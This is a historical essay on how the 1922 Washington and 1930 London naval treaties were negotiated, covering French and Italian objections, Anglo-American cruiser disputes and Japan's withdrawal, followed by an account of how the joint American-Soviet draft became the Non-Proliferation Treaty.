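De Bon rejected 175,000 tons, so on 16 December Hughes wrote directly to Briand. The conference released his letter and Briand's reply four days later, and the Morning Oregonian printed both in full in *Notes by Which Mr. Hughes Brought France Back in Line Are Published* (1921). Hughes first reported that the three larger naval powers had agreed, but that their agreement depended on France and Italy. He said Italy would accept a low limit if France did, so the French attitude would determine whether the conference succeeded.

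Hughes then applied to France the cut that the other three had accepted. France had seven dreadnoughts, the modern type of battleship that Britain had introduced in 1906. He calculated the result both with and without France's older battleships.

| Basis | French capital ships (tons) |
|---|---|
| Existing dreadnoughts | about 164,000 |
| Dreadnoughts after a proportionate cut | 102,000 |
| Existing fleet, with older battleships | 221,000 |
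| Whole fleet after a proportionate cut | 136,000 |
| Hughes's offer | 175,000 |
| French demand | 350,000 |

The offer was thus 73,000 tons above the strict result, and France would not have to scrap a single dreadnought. Hughes also said that without a treaty, Britain and the United States would soon have more than a million tons each, over six times the French total. Under the treaty, each would have three times the French total. He could therefore claim that the agreement doubled the relative strength of the French navy. The arithmetic was fair, but the claim depended on both countries finishing those fleets, and Britain at least would have struggled to pay for its own.

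Hughes ended his letter by saying he hoped France would spend its money on economic recovery, and that it would be "most disappointing" to learn that France planned to put hundreds of millions into battleships. Blatt reads this as a threat from France's largest creditor. Hughes made no open threat, but Briand was certainly worried about the debts. He told a meeting of France's defence council on 26 December that if the conference collapsed, France would have to face the question of its war debts to Britain and the United States.

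Briand was leaving for London when the American ambassador handed him the letter, and he replied from there on 18 December. He accepted the American figure for capital ships, which he called "attacking ships" and the most costly kind. But he said his parliament would never accept a similar reduction in "defensive ships", by which he meant light cruisers, torpedo boats and submarines. France had a long coast and distant colonies, and needed to protect its communications with them.

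The Auckland Star's *French Demands* (1921) pointed out that Balfour had already used much the same argument to defend British cruisers. It added that if coastline was the measure, Britain could claim many times the French tonnage. It was also convenient to call submarines defensive when they had nearly cut off Britain's sea supplies four years earlier.

Briand gave up less than his reply suggested. The day before, he and his closest adviser, Philippe Berthelot, had told the delegation that France could give way on battleships if the conference accepted its figures for smaller vessels. At the defence council, the navy minister, Gabriel Guist'hau, said he wouldn't "spend one centime" on the battleships the Washington terms allowed. Briand regretted not knowing this earlier, since he could have traded battleships for cruisers and submarines at the conference. De Bon had kept demanding 350,000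 tons partly because he had orders to seek equality with Japan. The French also feared that a low ratio for battleships would be applied to every other type of ship.

### What France refused

France demanded 330,000 tons of light surface ships and 90,000 tons of submarines. Hughes's original plan had offered Japan only 270,000 tons of light surface ships. The submarine demand was more than twice the 42,000 tons that France had built or was building, and it equalled what Hughes's plan allotted to the United States and Britain each. Albert Sarraut, who now led the French delegation, told reporters that France had based its demands on its own needs, not on the size of the largest navies. But in November, de Bon had orders to ask for equality with the strongest submarine fleet.

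On 22 December Hughes asked the French whom they meant to use their submarines against. Sarraut asked in return whom the Americans and British meant to fight with 525,000 tons of battleships. Paul Doumer, the finance minister, doubted that his colleagues would ever build so many light ships, but on 27 December the French government told the delegation to concede nothing. Britain then refused any total limit on its cruisers and destroyers.

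France could not change its battleship limit, but its refusal to accept limits on auxiliary vessels helped keep them out of the treaty's tonnage limits. This affected the treaty much more than an ordinary side concession would have. Unlike Japan, which had to bargain for the freeze on Pacific bases, France got this result simply by refusing.

The treaty still hurt Briand at home. Parity with Italy offended moderate conservatives as well as nationalists. Charles Maurras, leader of the royalist Action Française, called the conference a second Trafalgar. Raymond Poincaré, a former president, joked that Briand had come home, "opened his valise and loyally showed that it was empty". Poincaré replaced him in January 1922, partly because of discontent over Washington.

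Once in office, Poincaré guided the same treaty through parliament. He added a reservation that the tonnages did not express each country's maritime interests and could not apply to other classes of ship. Large majorities approved the treaty in July 1923. In private, the French navy considered it an "error" to think that France had made serious sacrifices at Washington.

### Why Italy was pleased with parity

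Italy wanted the same limit as France, set as low as possible. Hughes's figures met both aims, so Italy had little reason to refuse them and accepted immediately. It also had little power to refuse, since Hughes expected it to follow whatever France accepted.

The chief Italian delegate, Carlo Schanzer, had approached Briand beforehand. By Briand's later account, the Italians said that parity in capital ships was a political necessity for them and asked whether he would object. He consulted de Bon, who saw no harm in it as long as the smaller ships remained open. Briand then told the Italians he wouldn't oppose them. The French anger over parity in December was therefore partly anger at something their own prime minister had conceded.

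Briand and Berthelot warned that naval parity between France and Italy would give Italy "real superiority" in the Mediterranean, because Italy could keep its whole fleet there while France also had to defend the Atlantic. *A Naval View* noted that the Iberian peninsula divided the French coasts much more than the Italian peninsula divided Italy's.

In practice, France stayed ahead, at first keeping about a fifth more capital-ship tonnage than Italy. The French also wanted the limits on smaller ships set higher than Italy could afford to build. On 17 December Sarraut accepted "the principle of parity" on the understanding that France would stay ahead, while Schanzer believed he had won parity in every class of ship. Blatt calls the French version a parity that meant superiority. The two governments argued for years about what they had agreed.

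### China's gains and disappointments

China took part in the Far Eastern talks, which were mainly about China itself. Its government wanted to set its own tariffs and recover territory that foreign powers controlled. The Chinese delegates put forward their own general principles, but American and British delegates did much of the drafting. Elihu Root followed with the resolutions that became the basis of the Nine-Power Treaty, and Capistrano records that Balfour had also brought a draft treaty on China.

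China gained more than the general promises of the Nine-Power Treaty. Japan agreed in separate talks to return Shantung, and Britain announced that it would give up Weihaiwei, a port it leased in the same province.

China did not win control of its tariffs. The powers dealt with customs in a separate treaty and left further changes to a later conference. Their promises in the Nine-Power Treaty mainly concerned future conduct, so foreign states kept most of the rights they already had. *A Naval View* described Chinese hopes of political and economic independence as exaggerated. If China had refused to sign, those foreign rights would have remained and it would not have received the new promises.

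It is also unclear how far the promises covered Manchuria, where Japan claimed special interests. The historian Ryuji Hattori describes an unresolved dispute about this. Asada thinks Root's principles amounted to American acceptance of the Japanese claim. In Goldstein and Maurer, Thomas Buckley, who wrote a history of the conference, calls Asada's case unconvincing. If Asada is right, the powers quietly weakened their promise to China in the region where Japan was most likely to break it.

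Japan still found the treaty an obstacle. In the note its ambassador delivered just after the attack on Pearl Harbor began in 1941, Japan blamed a system like the Nine-Power Treaty for "the present predicament of East Asia". Japan was justifying a war, so the note is weak evidence of the war's causes, but the complaint suggests that China's gains on paper had some value.

### Rank, exclusion and security

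Governments and their critics raised three grievances about the Washington terms: low rank (such as France's equality with Italy or Japan's smaller ratio), exclusion from the talks that settled the terms, and loss of security. A state could have one of these grievances without the others. France was angry about its rank in battleships even though its navy did not plan to build any soon, and Japan objected to its ratio although it had taken part in the talks from the start.

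Exclusion from the negotiations seems to have changed later policy least. It embarrassed Briand, but once he and his country were included, France protected the ships its navy most wanted. The Netherlands, which was not one of the five naval powers, also complained. Britain had proposed abolishing submarines, which the Dutch wanted to keep as a weapon for weaker states. A Dutch spokesman said in December 1921 that a few great powers had no authority to make rules of war for other nations.

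France's low rank under the treaty affected its diplomacy much more than its shipbuilding. France stayed out of the naval talks of 1927, and its naval staff advised against renewing the treaty in 1935 unless France could remove parity with Italy. The naval programme of 1922 put light ships first and aimed for a 25 per cent margin over Italy, but French planners had wanted both before the conference.

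The role of security in France's response is harder to judge. France feared Germany most, and the naval treaty did nothing to address that fear. Blatt suggests that Britain and the United States might have obtained limits on French submarines and light ships if they had jointly offered the guarantee they had promised in 1919. Lloyd George discussed such an exchange with Briand, and later with Poincaré, but offered little. France's refusal to accept those limits may therefore have been less firm than it looked in December.

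The freeze on bases arguably improved Japan's security. *A Naval View* estimated that Japan could take Guam and most of the Philippines within about two weeks of a war starting, though the commentary was a criticism of the treaty, and stressing Japan's gains helped its case. But the freeze did not limit the American industry that worried Kanji Kato.

The usual reply to all these complaints is that the treaty allowed the lesser navies more than they could afford. The reply is strong for France, which could lay down 70,000 tons of new capital ships during the ten-year halt but did not launch its first new battleship until 1935. The treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, yet France completed only seven of the twenty-one large ones its navy requested, and Italy also completed seven. Engvig blames French finances and slow dockyards, not the treaty. But the reply does not remove the grievance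 over rank, because a limit that a country cannot reach still places it publicly below its rivals.

Tomosaburo Kato made the same argument about Japan, which was spending nearly half its national revenue on its navy, by the estimate in *A Naval View*. His officers were harder to persuade. He considered bringing in civilian navy ministers and putting the Naval General Staff firmly under the ministry, but he was already ill and died in 1923. According to the Japan Society's review of a later book by Asada, the General Staff then began to fight the ministry over the size of the fleet. *Return to great power competition*, a study of the navy's publicity, describes how journalists with naval connections took up both sides in public.

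The Japanese belief that a 60 per cent ratio was both unsafe and humiliating changed later policy more than any French complaint did. In Kanji Kato's case, the concerns about safety and humiliation are almost impossible to separate. His followers were strongest in the General Staff, where Suetsugu, who had drafted the dissenting message from Washington, became head of the Operations Section.

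## What happened when Britain and the United States disagreed, and when they agreed again?

Britain and the United States quarrelled over cruisers at Geneva in 1927, and the conference ended without a treaty. They settled most of the quarrel between themselves in 1929, and a year later in London they and Japan agreed on limits for auxiliary vessels. By 1935 they both opposed Japan's demand for an equal navy, and Japan walked out of the talks. New limits thus required Anglo-American agreement, but that agreement was not enough once Japan refused.

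### France and Italy decline

In February 1927 President Calvin Coolidge invited the other four members of the Five-Power Treaty to Geneva to negotiate limits on the ships the treaty had left unrestricted. Italy and France declined. Briand, again foreign minister, handed over the French refusal on 15 February, and the American ambassador cabled a translation home in *The Ambassador in France (Herrick) to the Secretary of State* (1927).

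The League of Nations was already preparing a general disarmament conference, and France did not want five states to decide the naval question separately. Other governments would later have to accept principles they had no chance to discuss, which France thought contrary to the equality of states. France conceded that a few navies could agree on battleship limits among themselves, because hardly anyone else had battleships, but every navy had cruisers, destroyers or submarines. France also wanted land, sea and air forces considered together. It wanted each state to have one total tonnage to divide among ship types as it chose, while the American plan set a separate limit for each type.

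Finally, France pointed out that at a conference in Rome in 1924, states that had been absent from Washington refused to apply the Washington principles even to battleships. France saw no reason why they would be more willing to accept a second set of rules made without them.

These principles suited a government that wanted to keep building submarines and light ships. But the Rome precedent was a fair point, and the refusal weakened the conference before it met. Time observed that France and Italy relied on submarines more than other naval powers, so without them the conference could not seriously limit submarines or the ships that hunted them.

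### Seventy cruisers

The three remaining delegations met on 20 June 1927. Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, uses British, American and Japanese records to trace their dispute. Hugh Gibson, the American ambassador to Belgium, proposed extending the 5:5:3 ratio to all auxiliary vessels. The United States and Britain would each have 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers, and Japan 150,000 to 180,000.

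William Bridgeman, the First Lord of the Admiralty, wanted to divide cruisers into two classes. Britain would accept the ratio for heavy cruisers, which displaced up to 10,000 tons and carried 8-inch guns, the largest the 1922 treaty allowed. It wanted no ratio for future light cruisers, which would displace no more than 7,500 tons and carry 6-inch guns. Britain said it needed fifteen heavy cruisers and fifty-five light ones. Its figure for total cruiser tonnage was 607,950, more than twice the highest American figure.

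Admiral John Jellicoe, who had commanded the British fleet at Jutland, explained to the conference how Britain had arrived at seventy cruisers. The main fleet needed twenty-five, at five for every three capital ships. Of the other forty-five, about twelve would be refitting or refuelling at any time, which left one cruiser for every 2,500 miles of an 80,000-mile network of sea routes. He also admitted that no conceivable force could stop every raider, which, as Fanning points out, made seventy look as arbitrary as any other number.

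The dispute over guns came partly from geography. Britain had bases around the world, so smaller ships served it well. The U.S. Naval Institute's *From 1 June to 1 July* (1927) noted that the British plan would also make Britain's forty or more large liners more valuable in wartime. A liner could carry 6-inch guns but not 8-inch ones, so it could not fight a heavy cruiser on equal terms.

The United States had few overseas bases, and the freeze Japan had won in 1921 kept the Americans from developing Guam and Manila. In 1925 the navy's senior officer recommended 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns, among other measures, to make up for the missing bases, according to the historian Roger Dingman (U.S. Naval Institute, 2010). The concession that helped settle the ratio with Japan therefore made agreement with Britain harder.

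A disagreement about parity lay behind the technical dispute. The Americans wanted the right to a cruiser fleet as large as Britain's, however many ships they built. British ministers replied that the two countries' needs differed, but disagreed among themselves about whether to concede equality anyway. Bridgeman told the Americans that he accepted it. Churchill, now chancellor of the exchequer, complained that the Americans wanted parity for prestige, and in July the Cabinet instructed the delegation not to grant it in light cruisers. Churchill also argued that a failed conference would do little harm because the United States would probably build only about ten cruisers, but within two years Congress had authorised fifteen.

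On 5 July the Americans announced that they would not consider a cruiser limit above 400,000 tons. The British were shocked, and Lord Cecil, Bridgeman's fellow delegate, asked whether this was an ultimatum.

### Japan tries to mediate

According to the news report *Disputed Points* (1927), the chief Japanese delegate, Admiral Makoto Saito, told Gibson in June that Japan could accept the Washington ratio only for capital ships. But a bank crisis that spring had given Tokyo a strong reason to save money. On 8 July his delegation suggested limiting the combined tonnage of cruisers and destroyers to 450,000 each for Britain and the United States and 300,000 for Japan.

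Gibson then said that if Britain and Japan could agree on the main points, the United States might join them. After two days of talks they produced a compromise on 17 July:

- Britain and the United States would each have up to 500,000 tons of surface auxiliary vessels, and Japan 325,000, or 65 per cent.
- Britain and the United States would each have twelve heavy cruisers, and Japan eight.
- New light cruisers would carry only 6-inch guns.
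- Each navy could keep some ships that had passed the agreed age limit.

The American delegation advised Washington to reject the proposal. Congress had authorised no auxiliary vessels between 1904 and 1916, so the older American ships were worth much less than the British and Japanese ones. The delegates also disliked Japan's higher ratio and the rule on guns. The British Cabinet called its delegates home and, after a stormy meeting, refused to give way on the 6-inch gun. Tokyo was also dissatisfied, and on 20 July it told its delegation to ask for 70 per cent.

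Guns then became a bigger obstacle than tonnage. Time reported that the British and Americans had agreed on 450,000 tons of cruisers as a basis for limits, but at the beginning of August the news report *Naval Limitation* (1927) described American freedom to build cruisers with 8-inch guns as the crux. Japan made a final proposal to pause new building until 1931, which Britain and the United States both rejected. In the Sun (Auckland)'s *Saito Hopeful* (1927), Saito explained that Japan had offered a compromise because the remaining differences were between Britain and the United States. The conference ended on 4 August.

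On the third test, Geneva is good evidence that new limits depended on Britain and the United States. An agreement between Britain and Japan was useless without American consent, and Japan spent much of the conference trying to get Britain and the United States to agree. But if they had settled the cruiser dispute, Japan's claim to more than 60 per cent would have caused a separate quarrel. The dispute prevented a wider agreement but did not end the 1922 treaty. Neither Britain nor the United States gave notice to end it, and its limits on capital ships stayed in force.

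Fanning blames the failure at Geneva mainly on leaders who did not care enough about success. Coolidge spent the summer in South Dakota and ruled out any compromise, while Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, took little interest. Geneva is therefore a weaker test than it first appears, because more determined governments might have found a solution.

### MacDonald and Hoover

Relations worsened in 1928. Britain and France agreed privately to support limits on heavy cruisers and large submarines, but none on cruisers with smaller guns. The Americans had rejected similar terms at Geneva, and they rejected these in September. The American navy had asked Congress for seventy-one ships costing $725 million. After a campaign by peace groups, Congress approved fifteen heavy cruisers and an aircraft carrier in February 1929. Hall (1982), in an Oxford thesis on the two navies, places the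 low point of Anglo-American relations in this period.

Herbert Hoover, a Quaker who disliked military spending, became president in March 1929, and Ramsay MacDonald formed a Labour government in Britain a few months later. They kept the negotiations in civilian hands. In April Gibson had suggested a "yardstick", a formula that would compare cruisers by displacement, guns and perhaps speed, so that a larger number of small ships could count as equal to fewer large ones. No one produced a usable formula, but the idea gave both governments a way to reopen the talks.

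MacDonald accepted parity in every class and reduced Britain's requirement from seventy cruisers to sixty, and later to fifty. The main remaining question was how many heavy cruisers the United States could have. The American navy wanted twenty-one, and MacDonald offered eighteen. Henry Stimson, Hoover's secretary of state, later explained that if the United States had twenty-one, Japan would demand more for itself, and Australia and New Zealand would then want more too.

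Japan followed these talks through its ambassador in London, Tsuneo Matsudaira, who told MacDonald that Japan could accept eighteen American and fifteen British heavy cruisers if it had twelve. The final treaty used exactly these numbers. MacDonald was negotiating with Japan while he negotiated with Hoover, which weakens the case that Britain and the United States fixed the terms before anyone else had a say. Stimson even suspected MacDonald of using Japan's requests to lower the American figure.

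MacDonald visited the United States in October 1929 and talked with Hoover at the White House and at the president's camp on the Rapidan river in Virginia. They signed nothing and left the final cruiser figures open, but the remaining gap was small enough that on 7 October Britain invited the other four Washington powers to London.

This was much closer to a two-power core than in 1921, when Hughes surprised the British with his figures. The French saw it that way too, and suspected a secret agreement at the Rapidan, which American diplomats denied. In a memorandum, the French foreign ministry complained that the English figures assumed France would resign itself to the percentage it was given, and added that politically France did not need "success at any price".

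### The London bargain of 1930

The conference opened on 21 January 1930. According to Dingman, British code-breakers were reading both American and Japanese messages. Stimson had stopped American code-breaking the year before.

The Americans and British returned to heavy cruisers on 3 February. MacDonald again refused to let the United States have twenty-one, but agreed to eighteen if it reduced its total cruiser tonnage. The American delegates voted the next day to accept. Their navy's General Board, a committee of senior officers that advised on ship design, still objected. One of its members had argued that a cruiser with 6-inch guns would have no chance against one with 8-inch guns. But Hoover had chosen Admiral William Pratt as the delegation's technical adviser, and Pratt favoured a new 6-inch gun that fired much faster than the older model. One opponent estimated that 70 to 80 per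 cent of American naval officers disagreed with Pratt. The civilians accepted his advice anyway, which suggests that a lack of political will had been a larger obstacle in 1927 than gun design.

Japan's terms were harder to settle. On 26 November 1929 its Cabinet had adopted three demands, which the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* sets out: 70 per cent of American strength in auxiliary vessels as a whole, 70 per cent in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines. When the formal sessions reached deadlock, David Reed, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, and Matsudaira worked out a compromise in private. The treaty's limits for the three navies, in tons, were:

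| Type | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 (18 ships) | 146,800 (15 ships) | 108,400 (12 ships) | 60.2% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70.0% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.75% |

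Japan thus received nearly 70 per cent of the American tonnage overall but only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, which both navies considered the most important ships after battleships. Reed and Matsudaira softened the heavy-cruiser limit with a timetable. The newspaper report *The Naval Treaty* (1930) records the British minister telling Parliament that the United States would finish only fifteen heavy cruisers before 1936, and the other three in 1936, 1937 and 1938. Before 1936, Japan would have about 72 per cent of the American heavy-cruiser tonnage. Japan could regard the next conference, due in 1935, as a chance to renegotiate before its share fell.

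The compromise was more generous to Japan than the Washington terms. In 1922 Japan had failed to change the central ratio, but now it had changed the figures for three of the four types and won equality in submarines. However, the submarine limit of 52,700 tons was a third less than the Japanese navy wanted.

Britain and the United States also had to agree on equal fleets even though they wanted different kinds of cruiser. The treaty allowed Britain 15,500 more tons of cruisers in total, but it let the United States replace each of its last three heavy cruisers with 15,166 tons of light cruisers, which would make the two totals almost equal. It limited light cruisers to 6.1-inch guns, as Britain had wanted. But as the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2019) notes, they could displace up to 10,000 tons, so the American navy could build them large enough for the Pacific.

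### Why France and Italy stayed outside the main limits

France came to London with the same security demands it had raised at Washington. It wanted a British promise of help against an attack, or at least a pact under which the powers would consult in a crisis. MacDonald feared that British voters would see a consultation pact as an alliance, and Hoover thought the Senate would reject it. Late in March, Stimson offered a limited agreement to consult if Britain gave France a guarantee. Hoover overruled him, and Britain never gave the guarantee.

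Italy still insisted on parity with France, but the French refused and planned ten heavy cruisers. The Italian foreign minister, Dino Grandi, joked that he would be shot at the first station across the border if he went home with French terms. If France built enough to stay ahead of Italy, it would threaten the margin Britain wanted over the European fleets, and Britain could not keep to the figures it had agreed with the United States.

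The negotiators solved this by leaving France and Italy out of Part III, which limited auxiliary vessels. Both signed the rest of the treaty, including its rules for submarine warfare. Stimson had already suggested to Hoover that the United States might sign with Britain alone if France would not change its position. The other powers could now reach an agreement despite a middle power's refusal, whereas in 1921 Hughes had told Briand that the success of the Washington conference depended on France.

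Article 21, usually called the escalator clause, covered the risk that a state outside Part III might start building warships. If Britain, the United States or Japan decided that such construction materially affected its security, it could exceed its own limits after telling the other two how much it would add and why. The other two could then make proportionate increases in the same type of ship. The clause was mainly for Britain's benefit, because Britain was the closest of the three to the French and Italian fleets.

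The clause made the treaty possible without France and Italy, but it also made the treaty's limits depend on what those two countries built. A large French programme could lead Britain to build more cruisers, and then the United States and Japan to do the same, even though neither felt threatened by France. Each of the three powers also decided for itself whether its security required more ships, and the clause gave the other two no way to refuse an increase.

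### The treaty fight in Tokyo

In Japan the Reed–Matsudaira compromise set off a struggle between the civilian government and the Naval General Staff, whose chief, Kanji Kato, had opposed the Washington ratio in 1921. Before the conference his supporters had held public meetings to tell people that 70 per cent was essential, and the American ambassador found the press, the public and officials united behind the figure. The government had helped create that unity, because its press laws discouraged papers from publishing much else about the negotiations.

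The prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, wanted to cut spending and keep good relations with the West. He argued that Japan could not win the arms race that would follow a refusal. Stimson hinted that Britain and the United States would sign without Japan, a threat he could not have made in 1927. Emperor Hirohito told Hamaguchi to make "every effort" to conclude a treaty for the sake of world peace. Kato gave way for the moment, the Cabinet approved the terms, and the delegates signed on 22 April 1930.

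Kato then tried to persuade the emperor to block the treaty. His supporters claimed that the government had violated the emperor's constitutional right of supreme command by overriding the naval chief of staff. The main opposition party, the Seiyukai, and right-wing groups outside parliament made the same charge against Hamaguchi. With support from senior statesmen and the public, Hamaguchi forced the treaty through the Privy Council, which advised the emperor, and Japan ratified it on 2 October. About six weeks later a nationalist shot Hamaguchi, who died of his wounds the following year.

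Hamaguchi won, but his victory depended on people who might not be in their posts next time. Kato's faction spent the following years driving the treaty's supporters out of influential positions in the navy.

### Japan leaves

Britain and the United States did not fully agree when they began preparing for the next conference in the summer of 1934. Britain again wanted about seventy cruisers, while President Franklin Roosevelt wanted lower totals for everyone. Japan made those differences less important that October by demanding a "common upper limit", meaning the same maximum for the three largest navies. The World War II Multimedia Database's *American and Japanese Delegates to the Preliminary Talks* records that Japan sent Matsudaira and Isoroku Yamamoto to the talks with this demand.

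Neither Britain nor the United States would accept equal fleets, but the British looked for a formula that would recognise equality in principle while each country declared what it planned to build. The Americans wanted to refuse outright. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Five-Power Treaty. The treaty therefore ended for all five members on 31 December 1936, the day the London limits also expired.

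Meanwhile, in June 1935, Britain made a separate agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35 per cent as large as Britain's, although the Treaty of Versailles allowed Germany far less. Britain told the other naval powers shortly beforehand but did not wait for their consent. The agreement angered France much more than the United States, so it shows that one partner could act alone without ending Anglo-American cooperation.

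The second London conference opened in December 1935, and the Japanese delegation left on 15 January 1936. Britain, the United States and France signed a treaty that March, but it limited the size and guns of ships without setting totals. It reduced the maximum battleship gun to 14 inches only if Japan agreed. Japan did not, so the limit went back to 16 inches.

In 1936 Britain and the United States agreed on the main question but Japan did not, and all the ratios disappeared. Dingman calls the arrangement after 1930 a three-power regime, which fits the evidence better than calling it Anglo-American. France and Italy could stay outside the central limits without ending them, but Japan could not. Britain and the United States had no use for equal ceilings between themselves while Japan, which had the third large navy, was free to build.

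### Was the ratio to blame?

The ratio had angered Japanese officers since 1921, and resentment of it clearly shaped the demand for equality. In March 1929 Kanji Kato and the navy minister, Keisuke Okada, approved a staff report that suggested abandoning the Washington limits. That was two and a half years before the Japanese army seized Manchuria, so the navy's wish to leave predated the conquest. More tonnage did not satisfy the officers who wanted to leave. In 1930 Japan obtained almost the overall percentage it had asked for, but Kato's faction fought that year's treaty harder than he had fought the 1922 treaty.

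But resentment alone doesn't explain the timing, because Japan had lived under the ratio for more than twelve years when it gave notice. Its aims in China also mattered. After invading Manchuria in 1931 and withdrawing from the League, Japan had more reason to expect a clash with the United States and less to gain from a reputation for cooperation. In 1929 it had wanted Western loans for its return to the gold standard, and accepting naval limits had been one way to earn goodwill. Still, Japan did not have to leave the naval treaties to expand in Manchuria, which it took while both were in force.

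Changes in Japanese politics probably mattered most. Hamaguchi had been able to overrule the Naval General Staff with the support of the emperor and a parliamentary majority. In May 1932 young naval officers murdered a later prime minister, Tsuyoshi Inukai, and party government ended. Dingman writes that by the time of the second London conference no one in Tokyo dared to oppose the admirals, although diplomats and even some generals warned against an arms race. Warship spending, which had seemed prudent to cut in 1930, had also begun to look like a cure for the Depression.

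Dingman also blames Roosevelt and Baldwin, again prime minister. Neither committed his prestige to the conference, and both had other plans if it failed. Roosevelt had already persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred new ships. A greater effort by the two leaders might have kept the talks going, but it is hard to see what terms would have brought Japan back. By 1934 Kanji Kato's old claim to an equal navy had become his government's policy.

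## How did a joint American and Soviet draft become the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 mainly limits states other than those that led its negotiation, whereas the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the leading negotiators' own fleets. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed privately on the NPT's central ban by the end of 1966 and presented identical drafts in August 1967. Other governments then added promises on civilian nuclear energy, disarmament and regular reviews, but they could not change the ban or the division of members into states with and without nuclear weapons. Nearly every country has joined, though many still object to that division.

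### Two chairmen at Geneva

Ireland began calling for a non-proliferation treaty in the 1950s, before either superpower did. The political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons (2021) explains that the superpowers took longer to decide how much the spread of nuclear weapons endangered them. In 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously approved an Irish resolution that already contained the treaty's basic exchange, in which nuclear states would not hand over control of their weapons and other states would not make or acquire any.

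The negotiations took place in the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, which opened in Geneva in March 1962. Five members belonged to NATO, five to the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, and eight to neither: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). France left its seat empty. China and the two German states had no seats, although the treaty mattered more to West Germany than to most of the members.

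As the committee's permanent co-chairs, the United States and the Soviet Union managed its schedule and could decide together when a text was ready for the General Assembly. Britain and the United States did not share control of procedure at Washington in 1921, where Hughes ran the conference alone.

Each superpower put forward its own draft in 1965, and the two were incompatible. That November the General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by the committee's eight non-aligned members, calling for a treaty that had no loopholes, set an acceptable balance of duties between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and was a step towards disarmament. The other governments had therefore published their conditions almost two years before they saw a joint draft.

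### The dispute over nuclear sharing

The main obstacle was West Germany. Since the mid-1950s the United States had kept nuclear weapons on the territory of its European allies. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023) describes them as nominally under American control but in practice available to the allies if the Soviet Union invaded. By the early 1960s Washington was also promoting a Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. The fleet was meant to reassure the allies by giving them part of the daily work of deterrence. Britain later proposed a variant called the Atlantic Nuclear Force.

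Moscow could not tolerate any arrangement that brought West Germany closer to the bomb. When the two governments first discussed a treaty in the spring of 1962, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wanted both German states free of nuclear weapons, which would have ended American nuclear sharing with West Germany. The proposed NATO Multilateral Force was hard to discuss because the allies had not settled most of its details. In February 1964 the superpowers were still worried about different countries. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that his government was concerned about Germany in particular, while Rusk named China.

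Two events in October 1964 made the question urgent. On 14 October the Soviet leadership removed Nikita Khrushchev, and his successors soon declared that a NATO nuclear force was incompatible with a treaty, so the United States would have to choose between them. On 16 October China tested its first nuclear device. An American position paper had warned in August that a Chinese test would lead other countries to seek their own nuclear weapons, for security or prestige, and had recommended a treaty with the Soviet Union that all states could join.

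The Multilateral Force was easier to give up than it looked, because President Kennedy had privately concluded before his death that it was a burden, and Lyndon Johnson reached the same view after winning the November 1964 election. Late in 1966 the Soviet Union softened its opposition to American weapons that stayed in American custody on allied soil, but it still rejected a NATO force.

Article I put this bargain in general terms. Nuclear states promised not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. The article did not mention weapons that a nuclear state kept abroad under its own control, so existing American deployments could continue. A new NATO committee, the Nuclear Planning Group, let West Germany and other allies take part in nuclear planning without owning nuclear weapons. According to McDonnell, Article I remained almost unchanged until the treaty was ready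 for signature in 1968.

McDonnell argues that the superpowers agreed because neither gained an advantage over the other, both were thinking about a danger years away, and neither could have hidden a violation as large as a multinational nuclear fleet. This explanation is persuasive for the two superpowers, but it leaves out what other states lost. West Germany, for example, lost the prospect of a share in a NATO nuclear force. McDonnell himself calls the treaty "a conspiracy of sorts" to deny the bomb to other states, especially the superpowers' own allies.

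The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated Article I, the treaty's central clause, in private, and most of the states it would bind saw the wording only afterwards. This makes Article I better evidence of a two-power agreement at the core of a multilateral treaty than anything at the Washington conference in 1921.

### What other states changed

On 24 August 1967 the co-chairs presented separate but identical drafts to the committee. They left Article III, on inspections, blank. The Soviet Union wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect every non-nuclear member. West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg already accepted inspections by Euratom, the European atomic energy community, and did not want to lose them.

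The co-chairs filled the gap in a revised draft of 18 January 1968, which let states negotiate inspection agreements with the IAEA alone or as a group. They also accepted several proposals from other members and made further changes in March and May.

| Subject | August 1967 draft | Final text | Main source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer and acquisition of weapons (Articles I and II) | Full ban | Unchanged | None |
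| Inspection (Article III) | Blank | IAEA inspection of civilian nuclear material in non-nuclear states, under individual or group agreements | Euratom members won the group option |
| Peaceful use (Article IV) | A right to nuclear energy and to exchange information | Adds a duty to help other members, with regard for developing countries | Mexico and other developing countries |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions (Article V) | Preamble only | A promise to share any benefits cheaply | Mexico |
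| Disarmament (Article VI) | Preamble only | A duty to negotiate in good faith | Mexico, Sweden and other non-aligned states |
| Regional nuclear-free zones (Article VII) | Preamble only | A separate article protecting them | Mexico |
| Review (Article VIII) | One conference after five years | Further conferences every five years if a majority asks | Sweden |
| Duration (Article X) | Unlimited | 25 years, then a vote on extension | Italy and West Germany |

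The other states thus rewrote or added most of the clauses around the ban. The limit on duration was probably their most useful gain, since the superpowers would need their votes again after 25 years. The duty to disarm was weaker, because Article VI required negotiations but did not set a deadline or require them to succeed.

The American and Soviet co-chairs rejected anything that would have immediately limited their own arsenals. India and other non-aligned states wanted the nuclear powers to stop making weapons, or at least to stop testing them, as part of the same bargain. Brazil and India wanted to keep the right to carry out their own nuclear explosions for purposes such as excavation. The co-chairs refused because nobody could distinguish such a device from a bomb.

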